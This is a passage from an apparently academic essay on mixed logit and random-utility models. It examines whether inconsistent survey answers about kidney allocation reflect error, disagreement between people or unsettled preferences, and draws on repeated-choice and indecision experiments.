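People still choose Patient A 51% of the time, but now they repeat their answer only 50% of the time, as in the plain logit. The same mixing distribution can therefore describe people who firmly disagree with one another or people who each waver, depending on whether the product over a person's choices is inside or outside the integral.

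Analysts nearly always put it inside the integral. Krueger, Bansal and colleagues (2019), in *Variational Bayesian Inference for Mixed Logit Models*, call this standard practice and point out that it assumes each person's tastes are unique and stable. They set against it two other views of preferences, in which people construct them at the moment of choice or discover them through experience. Their own model allows for both kinds of variation. On occasion t, person n uses the weights

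β_nt = μ_n + γ_nt

where μ_n is the person's usual set of weights and γ_nt is a departure from it that lasts for one question. Both follow normal distributions (bell curves). The spread of μ measures disagreement between people, and the spread of γ measures how unsettled the weights are within a person, which is very close to what "ambiguous preferences" means here.

*Sparse Covariance Estimation in Logit Mixture Models* (2020) notes that several answers per person make it possible to estimate both the variation between people and the variation within each person. *Context-aware Bayesian Mixed Multinomial Logit Model* (2022) cites earlier work by Hess and Giergiczny in which most of the variation was between people, but allowing for variation within each person further improved the fit. But Krueger and colleagues found that one way of setting up their approximation severely underestimated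 the variation between people. Writing the weights as the sum above avoided this without changing the model.

The repetition rate on a single question cannot show whether people's weights stay fixed between askings. Suppose a public that splits about evenly over Patients A and B repeats its answers 72% of the time. This would happen if the two groups above kept their weights between the two askings half the time and drew new ones the other half. It would also happen if everyone's weights were fixed but the gaps were smaller, at +1.6 and −1.6, so that logit error changed more answers.

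### Telling unsettled weights from error

Varying the questions helps more, because changing weights cannot reverse an easy choice such as Patient B over Patient C. A change in weights affects a choice only through the differences between the patients. Patients A and B differ by five years of waiting, so if someone's w varies between questions with a standard deviation of 0.7, the utility gap between them has a standard deviation of 3.5. Patients B and C differ by one year, so their gap has a standard deviation of only 0.7. The Gumbel terms have the same spread whichever patients are on the list.

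The table compares two people who each choose Patient A half the time. The first has changing weights and makes few errors, with λ at 3 and w equally likely to be 1.1 or 2.5 at every question. The second makes many errors but has fixed weights, so w is always 1.9 and λ is 0.5. A new patient, Patient E, is 50, has waited eight years and would gain ten years, which is better than Patient B on all three criteria.

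| Choice | Changing weights, few errors | Fixed weights, many errors |
|---|---|---|
| Patient A over Patient B (criteria conflict) | 50% | 50% |
| Patient B over Patient C (one year's longer wait, otherwise equal) | 98% | 72% |
| Patient E over Patient B (better on every criterion) | over 99.9% | 92% |

One option dominates another when it is at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one. In *A Separability Foundation for Random Coefficients Logit*, Sandomirskiy, Sung and colleagues (2026) state that, in general, a model with random weights and no error gives a positive probability only to options that are best for some set of weights, whereas a logit gives a positive probability to every option, including dominated ones.

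Another test could distinguish changing weights from logit error by halving all the differences between two patients. This halves the utility gap but cannot change its sign. If someone's changing weights favour Patient A three times in four, and there is no error, the share choosing A should stay at 75%. Under plain logit error, it should fall from 75% to 63%, because the gap is smaller relative to the noise.

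When patients are scored by a weighted sum, some can never rank first, even though no other patient is at least as good on every measure and better on one. Take three patients of the same age. One would gain 15 years of life and has waited two, another would gain eight and has waited seven, and a compromise patient would gain 11 and has waited four. If a year of waiting is worth less than two years of life, the first patient scores higher than the compromise patient. If it is worth more than one year of life, the second patient scores higher than the compromise patient. At least one of these conditions always holds, so differences in weights alone cannot explain why anyone would choose the compromise patient. People who do may be making errors, but they may also value a balanced record for its own sake, in which case the weighted sum is the wrong formula.

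The dominance test is therefore the clearest of the three, provided that everyone agrees which direction is better. A respondent who thinks older patients deserve priority would not see Patient E as dominant. Frequent choices of dominated patients are good evidence of error, but a low error rate on dominated pairs doesn't prove that the remaining inconsistency comes from unsettled weights. People who easily see that seven years is longer than six may still make many mistakes when comparing two complicated records.

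### How closely a mixed logit can fit

McFadden and Train proved that mixed logits can approximate almost any random-utility model. For any such model and any margin of error, however small, there is a mixed logit whose choice probabilities differ from the model's by no more than that margin, for every list of options and every kind of chooser the model covers.

The theorem requires the recorded attributes of the options and characteristics of the choosers to stay within fixed limits, and lists of options to have a maximum length. The options on a list must be distinguishable by their recorded attributes. Utility must be bounded and must change without jumps as attributes and tastes change. Similar people must have similar distributions of tastes, and similar options must have similar distributions of unrecorded attributes. Exact ties in utility must have zero probability.

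The proof approximates the true utility function as closely as desired with a polynomial, then adds a very small Gumbel term to each option's utility. These terms turn each draw of tastes into a logit, and averaging over the tastes gives a mixed logit. Because the approximation is a polynomial, the model's "attributes" may include a patient's age, waiting time, the square of age, or age multiplied by waiting time.

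McFadden and Train note that their theorem gives no practical guidance on which mixing distribution to use or how many polynomial terms to include, although they cite simulations in which fairly simple specifications captured complicated patterns. They also note that it doesn't guarantee that the data will determine the parameters. In an extreme case, where the polynomial and the mixing distribution are exactly right and there is no Gumbel error, the fit keeps improving as all the weights grow towards infinity, so no best estimate exists.

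It is hard to tell from a mixed logit's fit why survey answers vary, because missing information, disagreement and unsettled weights can all produce choices that some mixed logit fits almost perfectly. McFadden and Train say that the variation in the weights may reflect different tastes in the population, or that the model may just be a flexible approximation.

Applied researchers rarely include long polynomials, and most use the raw attributes. In *Approximating Choice Data by Discrete Choice Models*, Chang, Narita and Saito (2026) show when raw attributes are enough for a fixed set of options. The attributes must be affinely independent, meaning that no option's attributes equal a combination of the other options' attributes with multipliers that sum to one and may be negative. Mixed logits can then approximate any random-utility model arbitrarily closely on every list drawn from those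 options. Otherwise, there is some random-utility model they cannot approximate arbitrarily closely, whatever the mixing distribution, even if the analyst gives every option its own constant.

Three patients who differ only in how long they have waited (two, five and seven years) fail the condition, since 5 is 0.4 × 2 + 0.6 × 7. A linear weight on waiting, whether positive or negative, always ranks the patient who has waited five years in the middle.

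Counting attributes is usually enough to check the condition. With J options there must be at least J − 1 attributes, apart from special cases that arise mostly when attributes are coded as zeros and ones. Three attributes are enough for four patients, but Telukunta and colleagues' list of ten real candidates would need nine. Age, waiting time and benefit give nine attributes if their squares and pairwise products are included, but every extra term makes the estimates less precise.

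Chang and colleagues applied their result to sales of four DVDs with two recorded characteristics, one fewer than the rule requires. No linear mixed logit could approximate half of the 24 possible rankings well, or predict that many customers would switch between products 1 and 3, or between products 2 and 4. In their illustration, a shop that relied on such a model would stop selling product 2, and a quarter of its customers would leave without buying anything.

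The requirement is weaker when only one list of options matters. Mixed logits can match any set of shares for that list as long as no option's attributes are a weighted average of the others', with weights that are all positive or zero.

### What flexibility costs

A model that can fit anything leaves more room for different explanations of the same data. For instance, different mixtures of rankings can produce the same pairwise answers but give different forecasts for a choice among three options. *Random Preference Model* (Ghaderi, Jedidi and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with three options in which 65% of people prefer X to Y, 25% prefer Y to Z and 45% prefer Z to X. It lists one set of shares for the six possible rankings that reproduces these figures, with 40% of people putting X first. But if 15% rank the options XYZ, 40% XZY, 10% YZX, 10% ZXY and 25% ZYX, the pairwise results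 are the same and 55% put X first.

Choice data from every possible list of options would determine how many people rank each option first, second or third, but might not determine what share of people hold each complete ranking. Ghaderi and colleagues also write that choices often don't reveal how much of the uncertainty comes from the analyst's limited data and how much from people's own inconsistency.

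Restricting the utility function can make the mixing distribution unique. Sandomirskiy and colleagues use "random coefficients logit" for a mixed logit in which utility is a weighted sum of the recorded attributes, and keep "mixed logit" for models that allow any utility function. They cite a proof by Fox, Kim, Ryan and Bajari that, in a random coefficients logit, only one distribution of weights would fit the choice probabilities if an analyst knew them for every possible list.

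Sandomirskiy and colleagues give a reason to accept the restriction. They consider two decisions whose outcomes add up, such as which of two fares a driver takes in the morning and which in the afternoon. Their main condition, independence of irrelevant decisions, requires the probabilities for the morning choice to be the same whether the analyst studies it alone or together with the afternoon choice. They also require that people choose an option that is better in every respect at least as often as the worse one, and that tiny changes in outcomes not cause jumps in the probabilities. Random coefficients logit is the only model that meets all three conditions.

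Each condition is weak by itself, but together they greatly restrict how often people can choose each action. If three actions are worth 0, 2 and 7 and people choose the worst one 5% of the time, they must choose the best one at least 83.8% of the time. The first condition is a less safe assumption in medicine than in driving. A surgeon who wants to divide a year's transplants fairly between young and old will decide who gets today's kidney partly by considering the year's other transplants, even though the years of life gained can be summed across transplants.

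Sandomirskiy and colleagues interpret the ratios between the weights as taste and the weights' overall size as the inverse of noise. They leave open whether tastes vary between people or within one person. Their theorem does not cover someone who draws new weights between two decisions that the analyst treats as one. Such a person would choose some combinations of actions more often than others with the same total outcome, which breaks the rule that better options must be at least as popular.

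### Estimating the weights

The integral in the mixed logit has no simple formula, so analysts approximate it by simulation. The lecture slides *Simulation-Based Estimation* describe the core of the method as drawing weights at random, calculating the logit probability for each draw and taking the average. Maximum simulated likelihood builds on this:

1. Choose starting values for θ, such as a mean of 1.8 and a standard deviation of 0.7 for the weight on waiting.
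2. For each respondent, draw R sets of weights from the mixing distribution.
3. For each set, calculate the logit probability of every answer the respondent gave, and multiply these probabilities together.
4. Average the R products. The result is the simulated probability of that respondent's whole series of answers.
5. Take the logarithm of each respondent's result and add them up.
6. Change θ in the direction that raises the total, and repeat from step 2 with the same underlying random numbers until no change raises it further.

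With few draws, the average is noisy and its logarithm is too low on average. This distorts the estimates, so studies often use several hundred draws per respondent. Computing time rises steeply when weights vary both between and within people, because the computer must then simulate one integral inside another. Krueger and colleagues tested an alternative that replaces sampling with optimisation. In their simulations, it was between 2.8 and 17.7 times as fast as the two established methods and about as accurate or better.

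The estimates describe the population, but the analyst can also use them to work out where a particular respondent probably stands. Revelt and Train (1999), in *Customer-Specific Taste Parameters and Mixed Logit*, did this for households choosing an electricity supplier. They first estimated the distribution of tastes from everyone's choices, and then updated it for each household in the light of that household's own choices. With simulated draws β_r, the person's expected weights are

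E(β | answers) = Σ β_r L_r / Σ L_r

where L_r is the probability of the person's answers given draw r. Draws that make the answers likely count for more. *Mixed Logit Models*, another set of lecture slides, stresses that this is an expected value and not the person's actual weights, a point it extends to Bayesian methods as well.

In the divided public, a respondent who chooses Patient A once has a 95% chance of belonging to the benefit group, and one who does so twice has a 99.8% chance. Someone who chooses Patient A and then Patient B must have slipped once, because the model has only two classes. Members of the waiting group are more likely to slip, because their gap is 3 points rather than 4, so under the formula this person has a 72% chance of belonging to the waiting group. Their expected w is 2.1.

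With a normal mixing distribution, the same person's estimate would be about 1.9, which describes someone with settled weights who is close to indifferent. If weights vary within people, the person could really have cared less about waiting the first time. The two answers are the same in every case, so the description depends on which mixing distribution the analyst chooses.

### Choosing the mixing distribution

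Health researchers mostly choose the normal distribution. *A Break from the Norm?* (Buckell, Wreford and colleagues, 2025) reviewed mixed-logit studies in health and found that 736 of the 746 mixing distributions reported in 2022 were normal. Almost half of the papers did not say which distribution they had used.

The normal curve has one peak in the middle, so it fits a divided public poorly. In the kidney example, w has a mean of 1.8 and a standard deviation of 0.7. A normal curve with the same mean and standard deviation would put 52% of people between 1.3 and 2.3, where there is nobody. A reader would wrongly infer a moderate majority with extremists on either side.

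Researchers can use simulated data to test how much this matters, because they know the true weights. Buckell and colleagues simulated ten choices between drugs for each of 1,000 people, with a distribution of tastes for branded drugs that had more than one peak. The model with a normal mixing distribution did not recover the peaks, but a weighted average of eight models with different mixing distributions did. When the true tastes were normally distributed, both approaches did well.

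They also fitted the models to a real survey of 2,031 American smokers and recent quitters, who chose between cigarettes, e-cigarettes and neither. With normal distributions, the average value of menthol flavour compared with tobacco flavour was −$5.90. With a flexible distribution that allows for several peaks and long tails, it was −$12.78, and the two confidence intervals were far apart. Moving from the normal model to the best-fitting one improved the log-likelihood (the measure of fit from step 5) by 685 points, while leaving health harm out of the model reduced it by only 363.

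Forecasts were less sensitive to the choice of distribution, with the predicted share choosing cigarettes staying between 47% and 51%. Buckell and colleagues' conclusion that there is no evidence of any effect on predictions seems a little too strong, because in another of their datasets, on HIV prevention in South Africa, the predicted share of women rejecting all the products on offer ranged from 29% to 37% across distributions.

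Latent class models do not require the researcher to choose a shape for the distribution of preferences. *Random taste heterogeneity in discrete choice models* (2018) simulated travellers whose sensitivity to journey time followed a normal distribution, a log-normal one (lopsided, with only positive values) or a mixture of two normals. In all three cases, a latent class model recovered with high accuracy the weights that were the same for all travellers.

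Assuming the wrong distribution may also do less damage than some tests suggest. In 2008, Litière, Alonso and Molenberghs reported severe bias from fitting a normal distribution to effects that came from a mixture of two. *Misspecifying the Shape of a Random Effects Distribution* (2012) repeated the test with a variance of 0.08, which it describes as more reasonable, and found bias that was far less extreme.

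Wrongly assuming that the errors follow a Gumbel distribution can also bias the estimates. *Random Utility Models with Skewed Random Components* (2024) generated choices from lists of three, five, seven and nine options, using errors that combined the Gumbel distribution with its mirror image, which has its long tail on the left. Mixed logits fitted to these data overestimated the average weights, and the bias was worse for longer lists. They could also show variation in taste when the real variation was in the errors, so an analyst could conclude that people disagree about who should get a kidney when they actually agree.

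Normal distributions cause a problem for the dominance test because they always give some people weights with the wrong sign. A person with a negative weight on waiting would choose Patient C over Patient B on purpose, so the model can explain choices of dominated patients as a matter of taste. A log-normal distribution rules this out. It also keeps the average exchange rate between criteria defined. An exchange rate is a ratio of weights, and its average is undefined if the weight in the denominator can be zero.

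### Variation in scale or variation in taste

A mixed logit lets weights differ between people, but some of those differences may really be differences in sensitivity. In *The Generalized Multinomial Logit Model* (2010), Fiebig and colleagues tried to separate the two by giving each person a sensitivity of their own. In its simplest form, person n's weight on criterion k is

β_nk = σ_n × α_nk

where σ_n is the person's sensitivity and α_nk is their taste. In most applications, σ is log-normal with a mean of 1 and the tastes are normal. Many researchers then took a large estimated spread in σ as proof that some people choose more randomly than others.

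Hess and Rose (2012), in *Can scale and coefficient heterogeneity be separated in random coefficients models?*, argue that such a model cannot provide this proof. Choices depend only on the product of σ and α, and a mixed logit whose weights may be correlated can already reproduce any pattern that a varying σ could create. They illustrate this with 17,020 choices that 2,197 people in Denmark made between faster and cheaper routes. A log-likelihood closer to zero means a better fit.

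| Model of the weights on time and cost | Parameters | Log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| Same for everyone (plain logit) | 2 | −11,378.70 |
| Same tastes for everyone, sensitivity varies | 3 | −10,257.30 |
| Normal and correlated | 5 | −9,653.97 |
| Normal and correlated, plus separate sensitivity | 6 | −9,347.30 |
| Log-normal and correlated | 5 | −9,326.70 |
| Log-normal and uncorrelated, plus separate sensitivity | 5 | −9,326.45 |

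When tastes are normal, adding a separate sensitivity improves the fit by more than 300 points with one extra parameter, but the advantage disappears when tastes are log-normal. The improvement is therefore weaker evidence that sensitivity varies than it appears. The product of two log-normal variables is also log-normal, so the last two rows are the same model written in two ways, and the tiny difference between them is simulation error.

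The gain in the normal case may have come just from a better-shaped distribution. The normal curve was a poor choice for these data because, with uncorrelated normal weights, the estimated mean and spread for travel time imply that about 35% of people would prefer a longer journey at the same price.

*Correlation and Scale in Mixed Logit Models* (Hess and Train, 2017) explains the problem through correlation. If sensitivity varies, people with a large weight on one criterion tend to have large weights on all of them. But weights can be correlated for other reasons. Households that respond strongly to rebates on efficient appliances also tend to respond strongly to cheap loans, while people who dislike borrowing may want the rebate and not the loan. An estimated correlation of 0.3 between the two weights combines all the influences that raise or lower it, and the data can't be used to determine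 how much of it is due to sensitivity.

A researcher can test whether the correlations have the pattern that varying sensitivity alone would produce. If they do, Hess and Train would let the researcher conclude only that the data do not reject this explanation. They also mention a comparison by Keane and Wasi on ten datasets, in which the best-fitting pattern of correlations differed between datasets, so researchers can't assume in advance that a simple pattern will fit.

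This is compatible with the claim of Sandomirskiy and colleagues that the size of the weights measures noise, though the two seem to conflict. The mixing distribution shows how many people have large weights and how many have small ones. Calling small weights "noise" is a choice of words, because they could equally belong to someone who answers carefully but cares little about any of the criteria.

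Hess and Rose recommend using information other than the choices themselves, by relating sensitivity to measured features of the respondent or the survey, or to a separate measure of the respondent's engagement. This still needs care, because these features may also be related to taste. For example, older respondents might answer less consistently because they tire sooner, and might also have different views about how much a patient's age should count.

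## Experiments: repeated questions and the option not to decide

A simple way to find out whether a person's choices vary is to ask the same question again. Economists have mostly done this with gambles. Hey and Orme (1994), in *Investigating Generalizations of Expected Utility Theory Using Experimental Data*, gave participants 100 choices between pairs of gambles, and the same 100 on another occasion. They compared several generalizations of expected utility theory with the theory itself, which values a gamble at the probability-weighted average of its outcomes' utilities. For many participants, they could not establish that the generalizations were any better.

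An analyst who fits theories like these to inconsistent answers has to add an assumption about error, and that assumption can change the conclusion. Suppose someone repeatedly chooses between a sure $8 and a coin toss for $20 or nothing, and takes the sure $8 in 62% of the choices. One standard formula gives m dollars the utility (1 − e^(−rm))/r, where r measures dislike of risk. The two options have equal utility when r is 0.041.

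If the only errors are slips at a constant rate, the person has some r above 0.041 and slips 38% of the time. If r varies and there are no slips, r is above 0.041 on 62% of occasions. If the errors are logit errors with λ at 1, an r of about 0.06 and an r of 1 both give 62%, because beyond a certain point a higher r shrinks the gap in utility and brings the choice closer to chance. A person with an r of 0.06 would accept about $7.20 in place of the coin toss, while a person with an r of 1 would accept 69 cents.

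### Randomising on purpose

In most experiments the repeated questions are far apart, and participants may not notice them. Agranov and Ortoleva (2015), in *Stochastic Choice and Preferences for Randomization*, also asked questions several times in a row and told participants in advance. They wanted to separate three explanations for inconsistent answers: preferences that vary at random, mistakes, and deliberate randomisation. A large majority gave inconsistent answers both when the repeats were far apart and when they were in a row, and people who did so in one case tended to do so in the other. Agranov and Ortoleva (2022), in *Revealed Preferences for Randomization*, put the share at 71% for the announced repeats. Almost all the inconsistency came from hard questions, in which neither option was clearly better.

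A logit can reproduce these frequencies because it draws new errors for every question, even one that comes seconds after an identical one. The usual reasons for the errors are harder to believe here. Factors the analyst didn't record are unlikely to have changed in those seconds, and people who knew the question was the same could have been consistent by repeating their answer.

In *Ranges of Randomization* (Agranov and Ortoleva, 2023), participants went through lists in which one alternative stayed the same and the other changed from row to row, and they could explicitly choose to randomise in any row. Most people did so in most questions, and over very wide ranges of values. Someone who randomised only to break ties would do so in a row or two.

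Adeney's *Motivating Mixtures* reports an experiment designed to separate three reasons for choosing a mixture of two options: ordinary stochastic choice, a taste for mixing, and incomplete preferences. Stochastic choice explained most of the mixtures, and the other two reasons explained few. Incomplete preferences are the closest of the three to ambiguous preferences, so this is evidence against giving ambiguity a large role, at least when people choose between gambles.

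### The same kidney decision up to 20 times

Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, used repeated questions to study choices about who should receive a kidney. Participants made 60 choices between two patients in each session, and took part in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six pairs, three meant to be easy and three meant to be controversial, appeared in every session, once each in the first study and twice each in the second. The experimenters shuffled the patients' positions and the order of their attributes to make the repeats hard to spot. They analysed only the people who gave at least 300 answers, which left 19 of 30 recruits in the first study and 52 of 82 in the second.

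In the second study, people gave their own more frequent answer at least 99% of the time on the easy pairs and 86% to 88% of the time on the controversial ones. Five of the 52 people never changed their answer on any of the six pairs. In the first study, only one pair really divided people, and they gave their more frequent answer on that pair 90% of the time.

In one controversial pair, the first patient would gain ten years of life, had waited five years, had one elderly dependant, would work 20 hours a week after the transplant and was underweight. The second would gain 20 years, had waited three years, had no dependants, would work 40 hours a week and was obese. Participants chose the first patient 53% of the time. Average consistency on this pair was 86.4%, with a standard deviation of 14.4 points, which implies that two answers from the same person disagreed about a fifth of the time,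 compared with about half the time for two answers from different people. So about 60% of the variation came from lasting differences between people and about 40% from people changing their answers.

Carelessness does not explain much of that 40%. In two of the easy pairs, one patient was at least as good as the other on every attribute, and people chose the worse patient in at most 0.5% of their answers. In the second study, participants had to confirm each choice, and they went back less than 2% of the time, so they seldom thought they had just made a mistake. Their unusual answers were also slower than their usual ones, whereas people clicking through without reading would have been quick. On the evenly split pair, unusual answers took 13.7 seconds on average and usual ones took 9.1 seconds.

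The number of attributes that differed did little to predict who would switch. One easy pair differed on all five attributes, as the controversial pairs did, yet people were 99% consistent on it. How close the two patients were in the person's own estimation was a better predictor. Boerstler and colleagues fitted a Bradley–Terry model to each person's answers, rescaled each person's weights to the same overall size, and calculated the gap between the two patients. On the controversial pairs, a wider gap went with more consistent answers (a rank correlation of 0.54).

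A logit error would explain all these results, since it causes few reversals when the gap in utility is wide and many when it is narrow. Unsettled weights would also explain them. The dominance test could separate the two explanations, but only with a pair in which one patient is just slightly better. In the two pairs here, the better patient would gain ten more years of life or had waited six more years, along with other advantages, so even a fairly noisy logit would predict almost no errors.

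Boerstler and colleagues also fitted a separate model to each session and compared the models' predictions for every possible pair of patients. In the second study, two models of the same person agreed on 80% of pairs on average, and models of two different people agreed on 73%. The true difference is probably larger, because the models of different people had the advantage of using all of each person's sessions. A single session's 60 answers are too few to determine a model precisely. Even when the researchers simulated participants who followed one rule without fail, the models from different sessions agreed on only 89% of pairs.

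### Noise or a change of mind

In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) ran a similar experiment with more people to find out what causes the changes. They recruited 1,410 participants and analysed the 404 who passed the attention checks and completed at least three of the five sessions. Each patient had eight attributes. In two of the six repeated pairs, one attribute favoured one patient and seven favoured the other. In another two, two attributes favoured each patient and the other four were equal. In the last two, four attributes favoured each patient. On average, people departed from their usual answer between 6% and 20% of the time, depending on the pair, and least often when the split was one against seven.

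People's answers were less stable when their fitted scores for the two options were close. They were also less stable if people used more attributes and, to a lesser extent, if they took longer. Keswani and colleagues conclude that the instability is not just random noise, because it is related to how people deliberate. The result on close pairs is weak support for this, because logit error would produce it too. The measure of closeness is also a problem because it depends on each person's fitted weights. These are small for anyone who answers erratically, so every pair will look close for that person.

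If conflict between criteria makes people unsure, their choices should be less stable for pairs with more trade-offs, even after controlling for the gap in scores. The regression shows no clear sign of this, but six pairs are too few to rule the effect out. After controlling for the three predictors, stability still differs significantly between people but not between the six pairs.

Keswani and colleagues then divided participants at the median on two measures, the stability of their answers and the agreement between models of successive sessions. On both measures, 147 people were stable and 153 were unstable. Another 49 had stable answers but unstable models, and 55 had the reverse. People with stable answers came to rely on fewer attributes as the sessions went on. They may have been getting tired or working out what mattered most to them, and their choices would look the same in either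 case.

Among the 153 people who were unstable on both measures, the estimated weights moved a lot between sessions. This evidence is weaker than it looks because movement was measured as a running total of squared changes, which can only rise, and estimation error adds to it every time. Forecasting errors are better evidence. Keswani and colleagues trained a model on these people's answers from one session and found that its error rate rose as it predicted further ahead. The rise was clear for three of the four training sessions they tried.

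Independent logit errors cannot cause this rise in the error rate, because they would make a forecast equally unreliable for the next session and the one after. Weights that vary independently from question to question around a fixed average, as in Krueger and colleagues' model, cannot cause it either. The rise suggests that some people's weights drift, so that their answers today are more like yesterday's than last week's. A standard mixed logit does not include drift, though an analyst could add it. Even then, the analyst could not tell from the model whether someone had come to a better view or had merely got bored.

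### Letting people toss a coin

In these kidney experiments, people chose between two patients, but in *Indecision Modeling*, McElfresh, Chan and colleagues (2020) let some participants flip a coin instead. The patients differed in age, number of child dependants and how much alcohol they drank before diagnosis. In the first study, everyone saw the same 15 pairs of patients.

| Group | More popular patient | Other patient | Coin |
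|---|---|---|---|
| Coin allowed (62 people) | 581 answers (62%) | 74 (8%) | 275 (30%) |
| Forced to choose (60 people) | 751 answers (83%) | 149 (17%) | not offered |

If people toss a coin only when they think the patients are equal, then counting each toss as half a vote for each patient should give the same result as forcing people to choose. It gives the more popular patient 77% of the vote, compared with 83% when people had to choose. Ignoring the tosses gives 89%. McElfresh and colleagues reject both methods, although their test seems to treat one person's 15 answers as independent, which overstates the certainty. If the two groups had the same views, about 71% of the answers that would have been coin tosses went to the more popular patient when there was no coin, so many of the people who wanted to toss a coin had a leaning but preferred not to act on it.

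Ignoring the tosses assumes independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA), under which offering the coin would not change the odds between the two patients. But the odds were 7.9 to one with the coin and 5.0 to one without it, and they were higher with the coin in 13 of the 15 pairs. A mixed logit can explain such a change within a pair, but a logit with the same weights for everyone cannot. People with strong views rarely use the coin and people with weak views often do, so removing it mostly adds choices by people with weak views, which brings the odds closer to even.

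For one pair of patients, 90% of the people who had to choose picked the same patient, but 35 of the 62 people who could toss a coin did so. McElfresh and colleagues also describe two patients who differ only in that one has three drinks a week and the other has four. People who have to choose overwhelmingly pick the lighter drinker, but most people toss the coin if they can. An analyst with only the forced answers would infer a strong preference. It seems more likely that people notice the extra drink but think it is a bad reason to deny someone a kidney.

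### Five models of indecision

McElfresh and colleagues then compared five models of when people toss the coin. Each model gives each of the three responses a score, and the logit formula turns the scores into probabilities. Below, u is a patient's utility and t is a threshold that differs from person to person.

| Model | When the person tosses a coin | Score for choosing Patient A | Score for the coin |
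|---|---|---|---|
| Min-δ | The patients are nearly equal | u_A − u_B | t |
| Max-δ | The patients are very unequal | u_A − u_B | twice the size of the gap, minus t |
| Min-U | Neither patient is a good candidate | u_A | t |
| Max-U | Both patients are good candidates | u_A | twice the lower utility, minus t |
| Dom | Neither patient is clearly better on every attribute | A's smallest advantage on any attribute | t |

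The second study had 132 people in each group, and each person judged 40 random pairs. The researchers left out 26 people who could have tossed the coin but never did. They fitted every model to half of each person's answers and tested it on the other half. For the forced group, they assumed that someone who wanted to toss a coin would either reconsider until a patient came out ahead or choose a patient at random.

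| Model | Coin allowed: people it fitted best | Coin allowed: median test log-likelihood | Forced: people it fitted best | Forced: median test log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Min-δ | 29 | −0.85 | 26 | −0.47 |
| Max-δ | 11 | −0.90 | 31 | −0.47 |
| Min-U | 8 | −0.88 | 1 | −0.56 |
| Max-U | 22 | −0.83 | 1 | −0.55 |
| Dom | 0 | −0.95 | 2 | −0.58 |
| Plain logit | 5 | −0.90 | 4 | −0.55 |
| Random answers | 1 | −1.10 | 6 | −0.69 |
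| Neural network | 30 | −1.15 | 61 | −0.49 |

No model fitted everyone, and the differences between the models are small. A log-likelihood of −0.83 means that Max-U typically gave a person's actual answer a probability of about 44%, compared with 41% for the plain logit and 33% for guessing. The neural network fitted its training answers almost perfectly, but in the group with the coin it did worse than guessing on the test answers, so fitting 20 answers well evidently doesn't show that a model has found the reason behind them.

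Dom is the only one of the five based on conflict between criteria, and it did badly. This is weak evidence against conflict as a cause of indecision, because Dom is a crude version of the idea. It scores each patient only on the attribute where that patient compares worst and ignores the size of any advantages on the other attributes.

McElfresh and colleagues also point out that Min-δ and Max-δ beat the plain logit in the forced group, and suggest that people use a model of indecision even when they have to choose. But the better fit may come from a higher λ and have nothing to do with indecision. Without the coin, the choice depends mainly on the difference between the two patients' scores. This difference is twice the gap in utility in Min-δ and Max-δ, and equal to the gap in Min-U and Max-U. The researchers kept every weight between −1 and 1, so Min-δ and Max-δ could describe people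 with twice the sensitivity. The results follow this division closely, at −0.47 for both of those models and −0.55 or −0.56 for Min-U, Max-U and the plain logit.

### Several priorities in one person

Flanigan and Si (2026), in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, build conflict into the model from the start. They suppose that one person has several priorities, such as saving as many years of life as possible and helping those who have waited longest. Each priority is a ranking of whole decision rules. For any two patients, the model adds up the weighted evidence for Patient A, s⁺, and the weighted evidence for Patient B, s⁻, and keeps the totals separate. It then calculates

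r = s⁺ + s⁻ and κ = s⁺ − s⁻

Here r is the total strength of the evidence, and κ is how far it favours Patient A. If r is below a threshold, the person is indifferent. If r is above the threshold but κ is small compared with r, the person is in conflict. Otherwise the person has a clear preference.

Suppose the evidence is 0.35 for Patient A and 0.30 for Patient B, because one would benefit much more and the other has waited much longer. When Patient B is compared with Patient C, who has waited one year less, the evidence is 0.05 for B and zero for C. With both of the model's thresholds at 0.25, the person is in conflict over A and B and indifferent between B and C. A Bradley–Terry model gives the two pairs the same probabilities because it uses only κ, the difference in evidence, which is 0.05 in both cases.

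Flanigan and Si prove that score-based random-utility models, including those of Thurstone and Bradley–Terry, are a special case of their model in which both thresholds are zero and what a priority favours in one case never depends on decisions in other cases. The proof covers models in which each patient has one fixed score. Weights that vary between questions would distinguish the two pairs but would still not predict when someone would rather not choose.

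Flanigan and Si found evidence of such conflict in transcripts of interviews with 20 people about kidney decisions. Eighteen people showed signs of indecision, such as hedging and going back and forth, and eight showed them in at least two of their three decisions. One person said, "I wouldn't sleep well after making this decision." People hedge a lot in ordinary conversation, so the count of 18 may be an overestimate.

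Priorities that depend on several cases at once are a more serious problem for pairwise surveys. Suppose a younger and an older patient could each use either of two kidneys. Someone cares a great deal that each patient gets one, and very slightly favours the young. Their main priority cannot guide their answer to a question about one kidney alone, because the fair answer depends on who gets the other. The slight preference for youth therefore decides the answer for each kidney, and a model fitted to those answers gives both to the younger patient. Flanigan and Si use an example with the same structure, but with a preference for family members instead of the young. They prove that when a priority is balanced in this way, no number of pairwise answers can reveal its weight.

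A fitted model can also mislead when the priority is less balanced. A person who wants 55% of kidneys to go to the young and 45% to the old may favour the young in every separate comparison, and the fitted rule would then give the old nothing. In both examples a logit fits the answers perfectly, so tests of fit would not detect the mistake. Random weights would not help either, because the separate answers leave out how the person wants the cases decided as a group.

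### What forced answers cost

Flanigan and Si used simulated people to measure the damage from forcing a choice. Each decision involved five candidates with five attributes, and each of 40 simulated people had a known set of weights. A learning program asked them to compare two candidates at a time and assumed they always answered according to a logit model. The simulated people did so only when they had a clear preference, and used one of three other methods when they were indifferent or in conflict.

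| What undecided people did | Average loss | Worst-case loss |
|---|---|---|
| Tossed a coin | 0.5% | 21% |
| Followed the most important attribute that gave a clear answer | 1.1% | 17% |
| Chose the candidate most like themselves | 2.6% | 39% |

The loss is the value given up by using the learned weights, as a share of the difference between the best and worst candidates. The average loss is small, even though the weights were off by 14% to 24% of the largest possible error. But a rule that is nearly right on average can still be badly wrong about a particular set of patients.

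In other simulations, people could report that they were undecided. With both thresholds at 0.4, the program that used these reports had an error of 0.014 (on a scale from 0 to 2) in the weights after 100 questions. The error was 0.16 when people had to choose, even though their choices followed the logit exactly, and 0.34 when the program discarded undecided answers. Reports of indecision are useful because they show that the evidence is either weak or nearly balanced, which narrows down the possible weights. Letting people say which of the two applied made almost no difference. Forcing a choice worked better only when the thresholds were so high that people were undecided about most pairs.

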